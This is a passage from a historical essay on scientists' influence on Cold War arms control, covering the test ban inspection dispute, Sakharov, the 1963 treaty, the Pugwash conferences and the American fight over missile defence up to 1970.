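| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

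Better seismology accounts for some of the American reductions. By 1962 the Pentagon's Project Vela, a research programme that followed advice from PSAC's panels, had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Air Force had claimed. But no formula produced the exact numbers. William Foster, head of the new arms control agency, told Soviet diplomats in January 1963 that "political judgments of course came into play", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko replied that if the Americans could halve their figure, the original one had no foundation.

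The American formula of 1960 implied about 100 unexplained shocks a year. If five of them were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random and always found the evidence at the right ones, twenty visits would catch at least one test about 68 per cent of the time, seven visits 31 per cent and three visits 14 per cent. Inspectors guided by intelligence would do better. But while diplomats argued about the number of visits, nobody knew how often inspectors would find evidence at the right site. American scientists told Congress in March 1963 that their methods gave some chance of identifying an explosion, but they could not estimate that chance and had never held a full field exercise.

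### Sakharov and Khrushchev

Soviet weapons scientists were far less free to disagree with their government. Andrei Sakharov, the hydrogen bomb designer, calculated in 1957 that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people. Radioactive carbon would cause much of the harm, over thousands of years. The Soviet government published the work in 1958, when it suited the campaign for a halt to testing.

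Most of the evidence for Sakharov's private efforts comes from his own memoirs. In the autumn of 1958, while the Americans and British were still testing, Khrushchev decided to resume Soviet tests. At Sakharov's urging, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, flew to the Crimea to ask Khrushchev to wait, but Khrushchev refused.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists and officials that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would mainly benefit the United States and endanger the test ban talks. At dinner Khrushchev lectured the whole company about the note, and told Sakharov to make bombs and leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and the tests began on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons that he had helped to design. A year later he tried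 to stop a test he considered a needless duplicate, and failed again.

Bethe told Eisenhower that stopping nuclear tests would help the United States, and Sakharov later told Khrushchev that resuming them would help the Americans. Both physicists presented restraint as an advantage to their own country because their leaders thought in those terms. Bethe belonged to a committee with regular access to the president, and he could also lecture and write for the public. Sakharov could only send Khrushchev a note or telephone him, and he had no other way to press his case after Khrushchev refused.

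Sakharov's most promising attempt came in the summer of 1962. A younger colleague, Viktor Adamsky, suggested reviving the idea of a ban that left out underground tests, and Sakharov took it to Yefim Slavsky, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, who promised to pass it on and later told him that people at the top were interested. Sakharov was proud of this, and he may have helped to make the idea respectable in Moscow. But his effect on the decision is uncertain, because Khrushchev rejected such a ban when Western governments formally proposed it that August, and he held out for most of another year.

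### The misunderstanding over three inspections

In the spring of 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner, went to the negotiations in Geneva, which eight countries outside both alliances had joined, and explained the detection problem to their delegates. They respected him, and the Swedish delegate soon said that Swedish and American scientists did not really disagree.

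In late October 1962 Wiesner met privately in Washington with Fedorov, whom he knew from the Pugwash conferences. By Jacobson and Stein's account, he said he was confident that Washington would lower its demand if Moscow would again accept a small number of inspections. He meant to restart the talks, not to suggest that three inspections would be enough. On 30 October the American negotiator Arthur Dean also told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States had a small number in mind.

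On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and offered two or three inspections a year. He said Dean had told Kuznetsov that two to four would be enough. Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to agree by assuring them that the Americans would accept three.

Kennedy was delighted with the offer but disputed its premise. In his reply of 28 December, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), he wrote that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding" and that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten inspections. No American record of the 30 October conversation exists, but the interpreter supported Dean's account.

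Wiesner's part is harder to establish. Kennedy's letter does not mention it. At Geneva in 1963, Soviet delegates said that Wiesner had specifically suggested two or three inspections. American delegates firmly denied the Soviet account of Dean's talks but never denied the Soviet account of Wiesner's. This hurt their case with the eight neutral countries, whose delegates had learned their seismology from Wiesner. Some American officials conceded that the Soviets might have "honestly misunderstood". That seems the most likely explanation, since Wiesner had encouraged Fedorov to expect concessions without saying how far they would go. Khrushchev also had good reason to interpret the talks as offering a number he could defend at home.

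American and Soviet negotiators met ten times in January 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Foster explained that with three inspections a year, the United States would have to save one until the end of the year, leaving only two for the earlier months. The Soviet delegates wanted to agree on the number of inspections before discussing how inspectors would travel or what area they could search, while the Americans wanted to discuss these procedures first. Yet Wiesner warned in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the US government had no clear position on many of them.

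Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to accept five inspections, and Wiesner also thought five would be enough. Khrushchev would not go above three. He told Cousins that he felt betrayed and could not ask his colleagues for another concession after promising them that the first would settle the matter.

Wiesner suggested a way round the problem based on where Soviet earthquakes occurred. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he told Kennedy that about 38 per cent of them were in the Kurile Islands and 35 per cent in Kamchatka, remote places with few military secrets. He proposed keeping Khrushchev's average of three inspections a year for the whole country, as a total of 15 over five years, and adding a separate total of 10 for the Kuriles. The Americans could then make up to seven inspections in a single year. He thought the sealed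 automatic seismic stations under discussion, the "black boxes", added so little that the United States could give them up.

This was clever, but it would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter of a ban, was already telling foreign delegates that the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections. Three influential Democratic senators had told Kennedy they could not support his existing proposal, which was stricter. House Republicans had set up their own committee on testing and published a paper by Teller. Even a compromise at five inspections might therefore have failed in Washington.

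### The treaty of 1963

Kennedy and Macmillan kept pressing for talks. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) carried their joint letter to Moscow on 15 April. In June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. By early July Khrushchev was ready to accept a treaty that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow that month and agreed on the text of the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks.

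The negotiators could work so fast because each government could check compliance with this treaty using its own instruments, without inspectors. Khrushchev therefore didn't have to allow more than the three inspections he had offered, and Kennedy didn't have to persuade the Senate that three were enough.

The treaty resembled what the ban's opponents had wanted earlier. In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, had proposed banning tests in the atmosphere while allowing them underground. Dulles told him this was politically impossible. Teller had also sought an exemption for underground tests in 1958, though he attacked the finished treaty in 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty after Kennedy accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 to 19 on 24 September.

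The treaty permanently ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, and fallout declined, a large benefit to public health. But China carried out 22 more atmospheric tests after its first explosion in 1964, and France carried out about 50 in the South Pacific. The treaty also ended trials of bombs like the Soviet 50-megaton device, which were too big to test underground, and stopped the high-altitude explosions that designers of missile defences wanted to study.

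The treaty did much less to slow the design of ordinary warheads. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly one thousand nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty also did not stop other countries from getting the bomb, even though preventing this had been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a ban. His arms control agency had advised him in February 1963 that a test ban by itself would not be a significant obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons, but that it might make other measures easier.

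### The advisers' share

The West proposed the limited treaty two months before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which historians often give as the reason for the treaty. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, written shortly before the crisis, Kennedy already thought the two governments were closer on testing than on other issues. Coming close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba did make both men keener to agree on something. On 27 October, at the height of the crisis, Khrushchev wrote that settling it could make a test ban easier to reach. But the two sides still disagreed about the number of inspections, and the talks of January 1963 failed over it.

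Khrushchev's quarrel with China may better explain the treaty's timing. Chinese and Soviet leaders were openly at odds in July 1963, and Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Kennedy also wanted to put pressure on the Chinese bomb programme, and both leaders could see these advantages without a science adviser.

PSAC had made a bigger difference in 1958. Unlike in 1954, Eisenhower had a group of scientists who knew the secret data, had no stake in the weapons laboratories and told him that stopping tests was safe. Soviet and world opinion might have forced some gesture from him anyway, but without Bethe's panel and the Geneva experts he would have had little with which to counter the AEC's warnings. As a result, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or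 inspectors.

By 1963 the advisers had also helped narrow the remaining disagreement, through Vela and Wiesner's arguments for a lower inspection quota. They could not resolve it, because Khrushchev still feared spies and the Senate still distrusted the Soviet Union. Khrushchev said in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a concern that better seismology could not have removed.

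Public fear of fallout better explains which tests the governments gave up. Pauling, Commoner and thousands of parents had campaigned against radioactivity in milk and teeth, and a treaty that removed most of it was popular. In May 1963 even Thomas Dodd, the senator who had demanded Pauling's list of helpers, joined Humphrey in sponsoring a resolution for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water. The Nobel committee announced a Peace Prize for Pauling on 10 October, the day the treaty took effect. But underground tests did not put strontium in milk, so the scientists who still wanted to stop them could no longer appeal to the danger to children, which had won the campaign its public support.

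## Pugwash and the Soviet decision to limit missile defence

Jerome Wiesner and Yevgeny Fedorov, whose private talk in 1962 added to the confusion over inspections, knew each other from the Pugwash conferences. Admirers of the conferences credit Pugwash with a much better result in 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and gave up the option of defending its whole territory against missiles. These admirers say American scientists convinced Soviet colleagues that such defences were dangerous, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders.

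### Russell, Einstein and Cyrus Eaton

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The signatories warned that hydrogen bombs could end human life and called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Nine of the eleven already had Nobel prizes. The most junior was Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had resigned from Los Alamos. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) explains that Russell insisted the meeting had to look politically neutral. This was awkward because he was planning it with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist who led a communist-run federation of scientific workers.

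Russell wanted to hold the meeting in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of late 1956 prevented this. He then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, to host it at his lodge in the fishing village of Pugwash, where Eaton already invited educators and diplomats to discuss the world's problems. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957, at Eaton's expense.

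Eaton soon became an embarrassment. He compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television in 1958 and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union in 1960. The scientists distanced themselves from him, and in the early 1960s the American group decided to stop taking his money. (It was short enough of funds that in 1967 one of its fund-raisers asked him for $10,000 anyway.)

### How the conferences worked

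A small Continuing Committee, chaired by Russell with Rotblat as secretary, chose the topics and sent the invitations. Participants talked in private for three to five days and published a statement at the end. The organisers left plenty of time for meals and walks. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) considers this time critical to the method, because Soviet and American scientists had few other chances to get to know each other. Attendance reached 175 at the 1962 London conference.

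Most participants in the Pugwash meetings had some way of reaching their governments, and the organisers hoped they would use it. Rotblat did not intend the meetings to be academic. Wiesner reported to PSAC straight after the second conference, in 1958. In 1960 the chairman of the American group, Eugene Rabinowitch, tried to interest Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, but Kistiakowsky told him he was not at all sure the conferences had any value.

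Pugwash contacts can occasionally be traced to a head of government. In June 1967, participants at a small meeting in Paris worked out a formula for halting the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two of them, both French, had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and for a while they carried messages between Hanoi and Washington, with Henry Kissinger as the American go-between. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later said that these exchanges laid the groundwork for the Paris peace talks. The evidence that Pugwash influenced the Soviet decision on missile defence is much less direct.

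### The American group's accounts

Pugwash did all this on little money. The historian Paul Rubinson examined the American group's finances in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). In September 1962 the group had $35,805, mostly from small foundation grants. Its leaders estimated in 1963 that they needed $50,000 a year, but in most years they had about half that. In 1964 they took in $21,000 and spent all but $500 of it. By October 1965 they had $12,418 and a promise of another $5,000, but expected $26,450 in expenses.

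Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who ran the group, spent much of his time asking for money. In 1963 he approached about thirty foundations, and at least 22 of them were no help. Individual supporters sent small cheques, including one for $25 from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Feld complained in 1965 that most of his old backers were now giving to the civil rights movement. The Ford Foundation then rescued the group with grants that at one point came to about $20,000 a year.

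Karnofsky (2019), writing for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, estimated that $50,000 in 1963 was worth roughly $500,000 in modern money. He thought Pugwash looked like an impressive return on a tiny outlay. But he based this on a review of the literature, and the return depends almost entirely on whether Pugwash helped to bring about the treaties. The American group still relies on grants. Carnegie Corporation's *US Pugwash* (2025) lists one made in December 2025 for two years of general support.

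### The black boxes

Pugwash's most specific contribution to the test ban talks came from its London conference in September 1962, where a group of American and Soviet scientists proposed automatic seismic stations in sealed cases, soon known as "black boxes". An international body would supply the instruments, and the host country would install them but be unable to open them. Foreign experts would periodically collect the recordings and compare them with data from the host's own stations, so a government would risk exposure if it falsified its data. The scientists thought that enough of these stations would leave few suspicious shocks to inspect.

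Khrushchev took up the idea in his letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962, offering to accept three black boxes on Soviet territory along with the disputed two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more boxes and did not regard them as a substitute for inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, so the negotiators no longer needed the boxes. Pugwash had shown that it could get a technical proposal to the top of the Soviet government quickly, but the proposal failed because it did not settle how many foreigners Khrushchev would admit.

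### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys incoming warheads. By the early 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union were developing them. Several American scientists who had worked on the problem came to think, for two reasons, that a defence against nuclear attack was a bad idea, although it seemed obviously good to most people.

The first argument against missile defences was that they would speed up the arms race. A country facing a new defence could restore its threat by building more missiles, which was simpler and cheaper than building interceptors. Both sides would spend a great deal and be no safer.

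The other reason was that defences could make striking first more tempting in a crisis. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles and a defence that can stop 300 incoming missiles. Against a full attack the defence is nearly useless, because 700 warheads get through. But if one country fires everything at the other's missiles, and each warhead that gets through destroys one on the ground, the victim has only 300 left. The attacker's defence can stop all of those. Without defences, the attacker would have to expect retaliation from any missile that survived.

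A defence may therefore be too weak to protect a country that waits to be attacked, but strong enough to protect one that strikes first. In a crisis, each government would know this about the other and would have a reason to fire first. Real defences would be less predictable than this, but a frightened government might act on what it thought the other side's defence could do.

To accept the argument for limiting missile defence, a person had to believe that each country was safer if the other could always retaliate. This idea was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

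### Persuading Mikhail Millionshchikov

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista assembled most of the evidence on the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using interviews and archives that opened as the Soviet Union collapsed. His main example is Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led the Soviet Pugwash group.

In January 1964 the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Ruina had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, so he knew the technology well. Accounts of Millionshchikov's reaction vary, but they suggest he was deeply sceptical. He was more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him before and after thought the informal meetings he had attended in between had changed his mind.

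Some of those meetings belonged to a new Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised from 1964. Its small size and confidential discussions probably suited the purpose better than a full Pugwash conference, where delegates from many countries had a few days to get through a long agenda and agree on a public statement. An unconvinced Soviet scientist could go home, think about it and raise his objections at the next meeting. But Doty's group depended on Pugwash, since its American and Soviet members would hardly have known or trusted one another without the earlier conferences.

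Both governments intervened in these contacts. The Soviet Foreign Ministry at first preferred openly pro-communist peace organisations to Pugwash, but Evangelista writes in Kraft and Sachse's collection that Khrushchev overruled it after corresponding with Leo Szilard. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the US State Department at one point barred members of an arms control advisory board from holding bilateral talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices.

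The evidence that the Americans changed Millionshchikov's mind is strong by the standards of this subject. There is less evidence about the other Soviet participants. It seems likely that some of them changed their minds too, since at least one other prominent member of the group had also begun as a sceptic and the Americans put the same arguments to all of them.

Soviet scientists could also have learned the argument from American journals, but American writers made the case from the point of view of American security, which a Soviet reader had good reason to distrust. A few people worked it out largely for themselves, including Andrei Sakharov, who did not attend Pugwash but wrote to the Soviet leadership in July 1967 to urge a joint moratorium on missile defences. He was exceptionally independent, however, and without the meetings most Soviet scientists would probably have reached that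 view later or not at all.

### From the scientists to the leaders

A handful of men, chiefly the party leader Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister Aleksei Kosygin, made Soviet arms control policy, and the Pugwash scientists could reach them. The leaders respected Millionshchikov's superior, the Academy's president Mstislav Keldysh, who argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive missiles. Kosygin's daughter Liudmila Gvishiani, a specialist on the United States, attended several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and his son-in-law knew many of the participants.

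The Soviet government also monitored the conferences. At one in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences and a Soviet military man spoke against it. Their public disagreement attracted the Soviet leaders' attention. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of Doty's group that December. Evangelista identifies a KGB officer in the delegation who could have reported directly to the leadership.

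This shows that the argument could have reached Brezhnev and Kosygin, but there is very little evidence that a scientist put it to them and convinced them. Soviet decision-making was secret, so the lack of evidence does not prove that no one did. Millionshchikov wrote a report for the Academy in 1972 on Pugwash's first fifteen years, but its purpose was to justify continued government support, so he had a strong reason to emphasise Pugwash's achievements.

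The timing is a problem for the simplest account of Pugwash's influence. In February 1967, more than two years after Millionshchikov had begun to accept the case against missile defence, Kosygin told reporters in London that defensive systems were not a cause of the arms race. That June, McNamara explained the case to Kosygin in person at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin angrily rejected it. The scientists had either not yet reached Kosygin or failed to convince him.

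By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in late 1969, Soviet officials were arguing in public and in private that missile defences could be destabilising. They had evidently learned the argument, but they may have repeated it without believing it, since using the Americans' own reasoning was an easy way to show that they were ready to negotiate. They could also have learned it from McNamara and his colleagues.

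### Would Moscow have agreed anyway?

Brezhnev and Kosygin had other reasons to sign. They wanted better relations with the United States, and almost any arms control agreement would have helped. This can't be the whole explanation, since a government that expected its defences to work would have been reluctant to trade them for good will. But Soviet leaders may have come to doubt that theirs would work. The system they were building around Moscow had run into serious trouble, and some of their technical advisers thought no defence could stop a large attack.

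Together, these two motives could explain the treaty without Pugwash. If the leaders thought missile defence was hopeless, they would lose almost nothing by giving it up and would gain an agreement they wanted, whatever they thought about stability. Evangelista replies that important people in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology, and that no other consideration was decisive. If he is right, someone had to persuade the leaders that even a working defence would be a bad idea.

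The surviving evidence on how much hope the Soviet leaders still had for missile defence is mixed, and the two views are about equally likely. Even if Evangelista is right, Pugwash made the difference only if American officials could not have persuaded Moscow without help. That is plausible, because Kosygin had little reason to trust McNamara's opinion of what was good for the Soviet Union, whereas the Academy's scientists were his own advisers and could argue from Soviet interests. Pugwash may well have tipped the decision, but if it did, it was by giving the leaders one more reason to do something they were already inclined to do.

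The scientists are less likely to have changed Soviet strategy as a whole. During the 1960s, the Soviet Union moved from planning to strike first in a crisis towards making sure it could retaliate. Much of the pressure for this change came from within the armed forces, where Pugwash had little influence.

The treaty also changed less than its reputation suggests. As signed in 1972, it allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. By then neither government had firm plans to defend against an all-out attack by the other, and the number of Soviet warheads kept rising quickly. The treaty's main benefit was probably diplomatic. Together with the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles, it was the first deal in which the two countries limited their main nuclear forces, and it made later negotiations easier.

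### The charge of serving Soviet propaganda

Critics in Washington thought the Soviets were influencing the Western scientists instead. In 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd, published a report that portrayed the Western participants as dupes who "have not been able to compete with their Communist counterparts". Rubinson points out in Kraft and Sachse's volume that Dodd's evidence consisted of favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*.

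The State Department had a more serious complaint about the 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, where one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior Soviet specialist, told Feld that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies and that its statement served Soviet propaganda. President Johnson, who was afraid of looking soft on communism, stopped sending greetings to the conferences.

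Feld answered that an occasional propaganda success for the Soviets was "a small price to pay" for access to some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe. The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned him not to dismiss the complaint so quickly, because Pugwash was most useful when officials could try out ideas there, and they would stop if they lost interest. Weinberg had a point, since the American group was losing some of its access to its own government by keeping up contacts that Moscow would tolerate.

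The critics were right about what the Soviet government wanted. It chose the delegates, watched them and expected them to promote its policies. Fabian Lüscher, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse's book, shows that the early Soviet delegates repeated enough of the official line to keep the party's support while persuading Western colleagues that they were worth talking to. Some Americans understood the arrangement. In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller proposed limiting the speeches to the opening session so that the working groups could get on with their work.

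However, the charge does not fit the case of missile defence well. Americans brought the argument against missile defence to Pugwash, and the Soviet scientists who accepted it were moving away from their government's position at the time. Some of the same Americans also opposed their own government's missile defence plans.

Suspicion also came from the other direction. When newspapers revealed in 1967 that the CIA had been secretly funding private organisations through sham foundations, Feld checked the accounts and found that several of those foundations had rejected Pugwash's applications. He joked that the CIA must have considered the group too unreliable or ineffectual to fund.

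### What newer histories have added

Since 2018, historians have looked beyond the two superpowers. Kraft and colleagues collected studies of Pugwash in Austria, Britain, China, Czechoslovakia, Japan and West Germany that make it harder to treat the participants as a community with a common outlook. Japanese scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and objected to American and Soviet colleagues who took deterrence for granted. Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and stayed away for 25 years.

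This research has done less to settle whether Pugwash changed policy. In a commentary at the end of Kraft and Sachse's volume, Evangelista remarks that many of the chapters contain curiously little about Pugwash's effect on war and peace. Supporters and doubters of the missile-defence case therefore still rely on his own evidence from the 1990s.

He also disagrees with the scholars who often call Pugwash an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree on the facts and whose advice governments accept as authoritative. On missile defence, scientists as eminent as Hans Bethe and Edward Teller took opposite sides, and officials felt free to ignore either of them. The Pugwash scientists had to win people over by argument and personal trust, as lobbyists do.

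Christiansen and Simonen report that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said four or five of the main architects of perestroika, his programme of reform, had taken part in Pugwash meetings. They heard this second-hand, from a former executive director of Pugwash. The claim is believable, because several of Gorbachev's advisers did have such contacts. But those advisers also met foreigners in many other settings, and their attendance at a conference does not show that they got their ideas there.

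## The American dispute over missile defence and the end of PSAC, 1967-73

While American scientists were trying to persuade their Soviet colleagues to oppose missile defence, they were losing the same argument in Washington. Eisenhower and Kennedy had both declined to deploy a system after their science advisers told them the technology was inadequate. By 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and several powerful congressional committees wanted to deploy one. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow, and in June China tested a hydrogen bomb.

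Secretary of Defense McNamara made a last attempt that year to dissuade President Johnson from deploying missile defence. Von Hippel and fellow physicist Joel Primack describe it in *Advising or Legitimizing?*, part of their book *Advice and Dissent* (1974). McNamara brought in every man who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research. All of them advised against it except John Foster, who held the Pentagon post at the time. Johnson was more worried about the next election. On 14 September Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence a campaign issue.

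Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system, soon known as Sentinel, to stop the few simple missiles that China might eventually build. He spent much of the speech arguing against a heavier system to stop Soviet missiles, and named seven scientists who agreed with him. He did not mention that six of the seven had opposed the light system too. Primack and von Hippel call Sentinel a "Republican-oriented system".

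### The *Scientific American* article

Bethe and Garwin belonged to PSAC panels that had studied missile defence since 1957. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* (2022), Garwin describes their March 1968 article as a public summary of that work. In the article, they argued that any country able to build a long-range missile could also equip it to get past the defence.

One way to get warheads past Sentinel was to use decoys. Sentinel's main interceptor, Spartan, would destroy warheads above the atmosphere with a nuclear explosion. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon shaped like a warhead travels as fast as a real one, and radar has trouble telling them apart. The balloons fall behind once they reach the air, and a second interceptor, Sprint, would be fired only after that happened. But by then a Sprint would have time to protect only the area around its base, so most of the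 country would have had only Spartans.

An attacker could also blind the radars. A nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons loose from the air, and the electrified region absorbs and bends radar waves, hiding any warheads behind it. The defender's own nuclear interceptors could have the same effect.

None of this required secret information, but both men held security clearances and had to be careful. They based the article partly on a talk they gave in December 1967. *The Advisor's Dilemma* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) quotes a dissertation by Anne Cahn, which says that Bethe spent ten days on the telephone urging the Pentagon to clear the talk, and that Foster finally gave up a Saturday golf date to do it himself. Garwin remembered submitting it "for comment, not clearance" and receiving guidance on which facts about hydrogen bombs were secret. Both men could also risk annoying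 the Pentagon, because Bethe was a professor at Cornell and Garwin's contract with IBM let him spend a third of his time advising the government.

### Interceptors in the suburbs

An article about radar decoys interested many members of Congress in 1968 because the Army was looking for places to put the interceptors. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, counts ten major cities among the fifteen areas the Army chose. According to Time's *THE ABM*, the Army wanted the option of adding Sprints later, and these had to be close to whatever they protected. Von Hippel estimates that the Spartan warheads were about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and residents had not expected to live beside them. At a House hearing in January 1969, the Chicago congressman Sidney Yates said he had understood from a debate the previous July that the sites would not be near centres of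 population. The Army had then picked Libertyville, a suburb 25 miles from the city limits.

Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, offered to help the residents. Gronlund recounts that they wrote fact sheets, gave talks and spoke to reporters, so the Pentagon officials who came to explain the project faced an angry audience that already knew the counter-arguments. The officials considered the meetings a disaster. One of the Argonne physicists, David Inglis, warned in a national magazine that an interceptor might explode by accident in its silo.

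The residents worried most about accidents, which had little to do with Bethe and Garwin's objection that the system would not work. PSAC's scientists had been making the technical case against missile defence in private for a decade, while Congress kept voting money for it that presidents declined to spend. The residents' fears gave senators a reason to listen to the scientists.

Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel on 6 February 1969. Nixon announced a replacement, Safeguard, on 14 March. It would use much the same equipment, but away from cities, and its first two sites would protect fields of Minuteman missiles in Montana and North Dakota. Within a week, the Federation of American Scientists issued a statement against Safeguard in a newsletter that also asked whether the federation had grown "fat and lazy".

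Moving the sites removed the suburbs' grievance, much as the 1963 test ban treaty had removed the grievance over fallout in milk. This time the opposition survived, because senators had become interested in whether the system would work. Safeguard's supporters also disagreed about its purpose. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that some wanted only to protect American missiles and thought a larger defence of cities would set off an arms race, while others saw Safeguard as the first step towards that larger defence.

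### The hearings of 1969 and 1970

In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee heard no witnesses against the Sentinel missile defence system. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, set up a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee that heard from opponents. Bethe, York and the former science advisers Killian and Kistiakowsky testified in March 1969. They thought missile defence was strategically unwise, but the debate increasingly focused on whether the system would work. Opponents hoped that doubts about this would persuade senators of every political outlook. Wiesner, another former science adviser, called Sentinel "untestable", partly because the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in space.

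The administration looked for scientists who would support its position. In April Kissinger sent a colleague a memorandum titled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM", which named some who would probably favour the system. Spinardi found it in Nixon's archives.

Laird assured Fulbright that independent scientists supported Safeguard and sent him eight names. Gore invited four of them. The biophysicist Detlev Bronk declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". Edward Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner welcomed Safeguard as a step towards defending the whole population, although Nixon had said he did not intend to build such a defence. The fourth, Gordon MacDonald, a PSAC member, endorsed a very limited version. Almost all his colleagues on the committee thought Safeguard made no sense, and the administration asked them to keep that view private.

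Officials also claimed support they did not have. When Fulbright asked David Packard, Laird's deputy, which outside scientists he had consulted, Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, who had chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later, Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained to the senators at length why he thought the decision unwise. The administration did not consult PSAC itself until three days after Nixon announced the system.

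In 1970 Foster told the subcommittee that a panel of scientists, including opponents of Safeguard, had reported that the equipment would "do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Two of the panel's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore to deny this, and Goldberger testified that the deployment was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from every angle. The Pentagon released the report a month later. In it, the panel concluded that a more cost-effective system could be devised to protect Minuteman, and did not agree on whether Safeguard would stop a Chinese attack. Primack and von Hippel were firmly on the critics' side, but they took these exchanges from the published transcripts.

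### A tied vote and a treaty

In March 1969 Bryce Harlow, one of Nixon's advisers, estimated that the Senate would reject even the revised plan by 58 votes to 42. Nixon lobbied hard, and on 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50, with Vice President Spiro Agnew breaking the tie in Safeguard's favour. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, thought no public debate about a weapon had ever been so intense or so bitter. Scientists were only one cause of the opposition. Fulbright had a long list of other weapons that had cost billions more than the Pentagon had promised, and the Vietnam War had made senators less willing to trust generals.

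According to von Hippel, Nixon's government concluded that Safeguard had little future in Congress and decided to use it as a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union. The ABM Treaty followed in 1972. The scientists may have been lucky to lose the vote, because stopping Safeguard in 1969 would have left American negotiators with much less to offer in exchange for limits on Soviet defences. But Nixon would have had less reason to trade the system away if it had passed easily.

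The Army finished only the North Dakota site and declared it operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost at once to shut it down, and it closed the following February. By then the United States had spent more than $30 billion (in 2010 prices) on the system.

### The end of PSAC

After winning on missile defence, Nixon lost on the supersonic airliner, which he strongly supported. In spring 1969 his science adviser asked Garwin to lead a month-long study of the project, and Garwin's group recommended against continuing it. The White House refused to release the report. Garwin, still advising the government, accepted an invitation to testify before Congress, where he discussed the aircraft's noise and technical setbacks. Congress stopped the project in 1971 after a close Senate vote.

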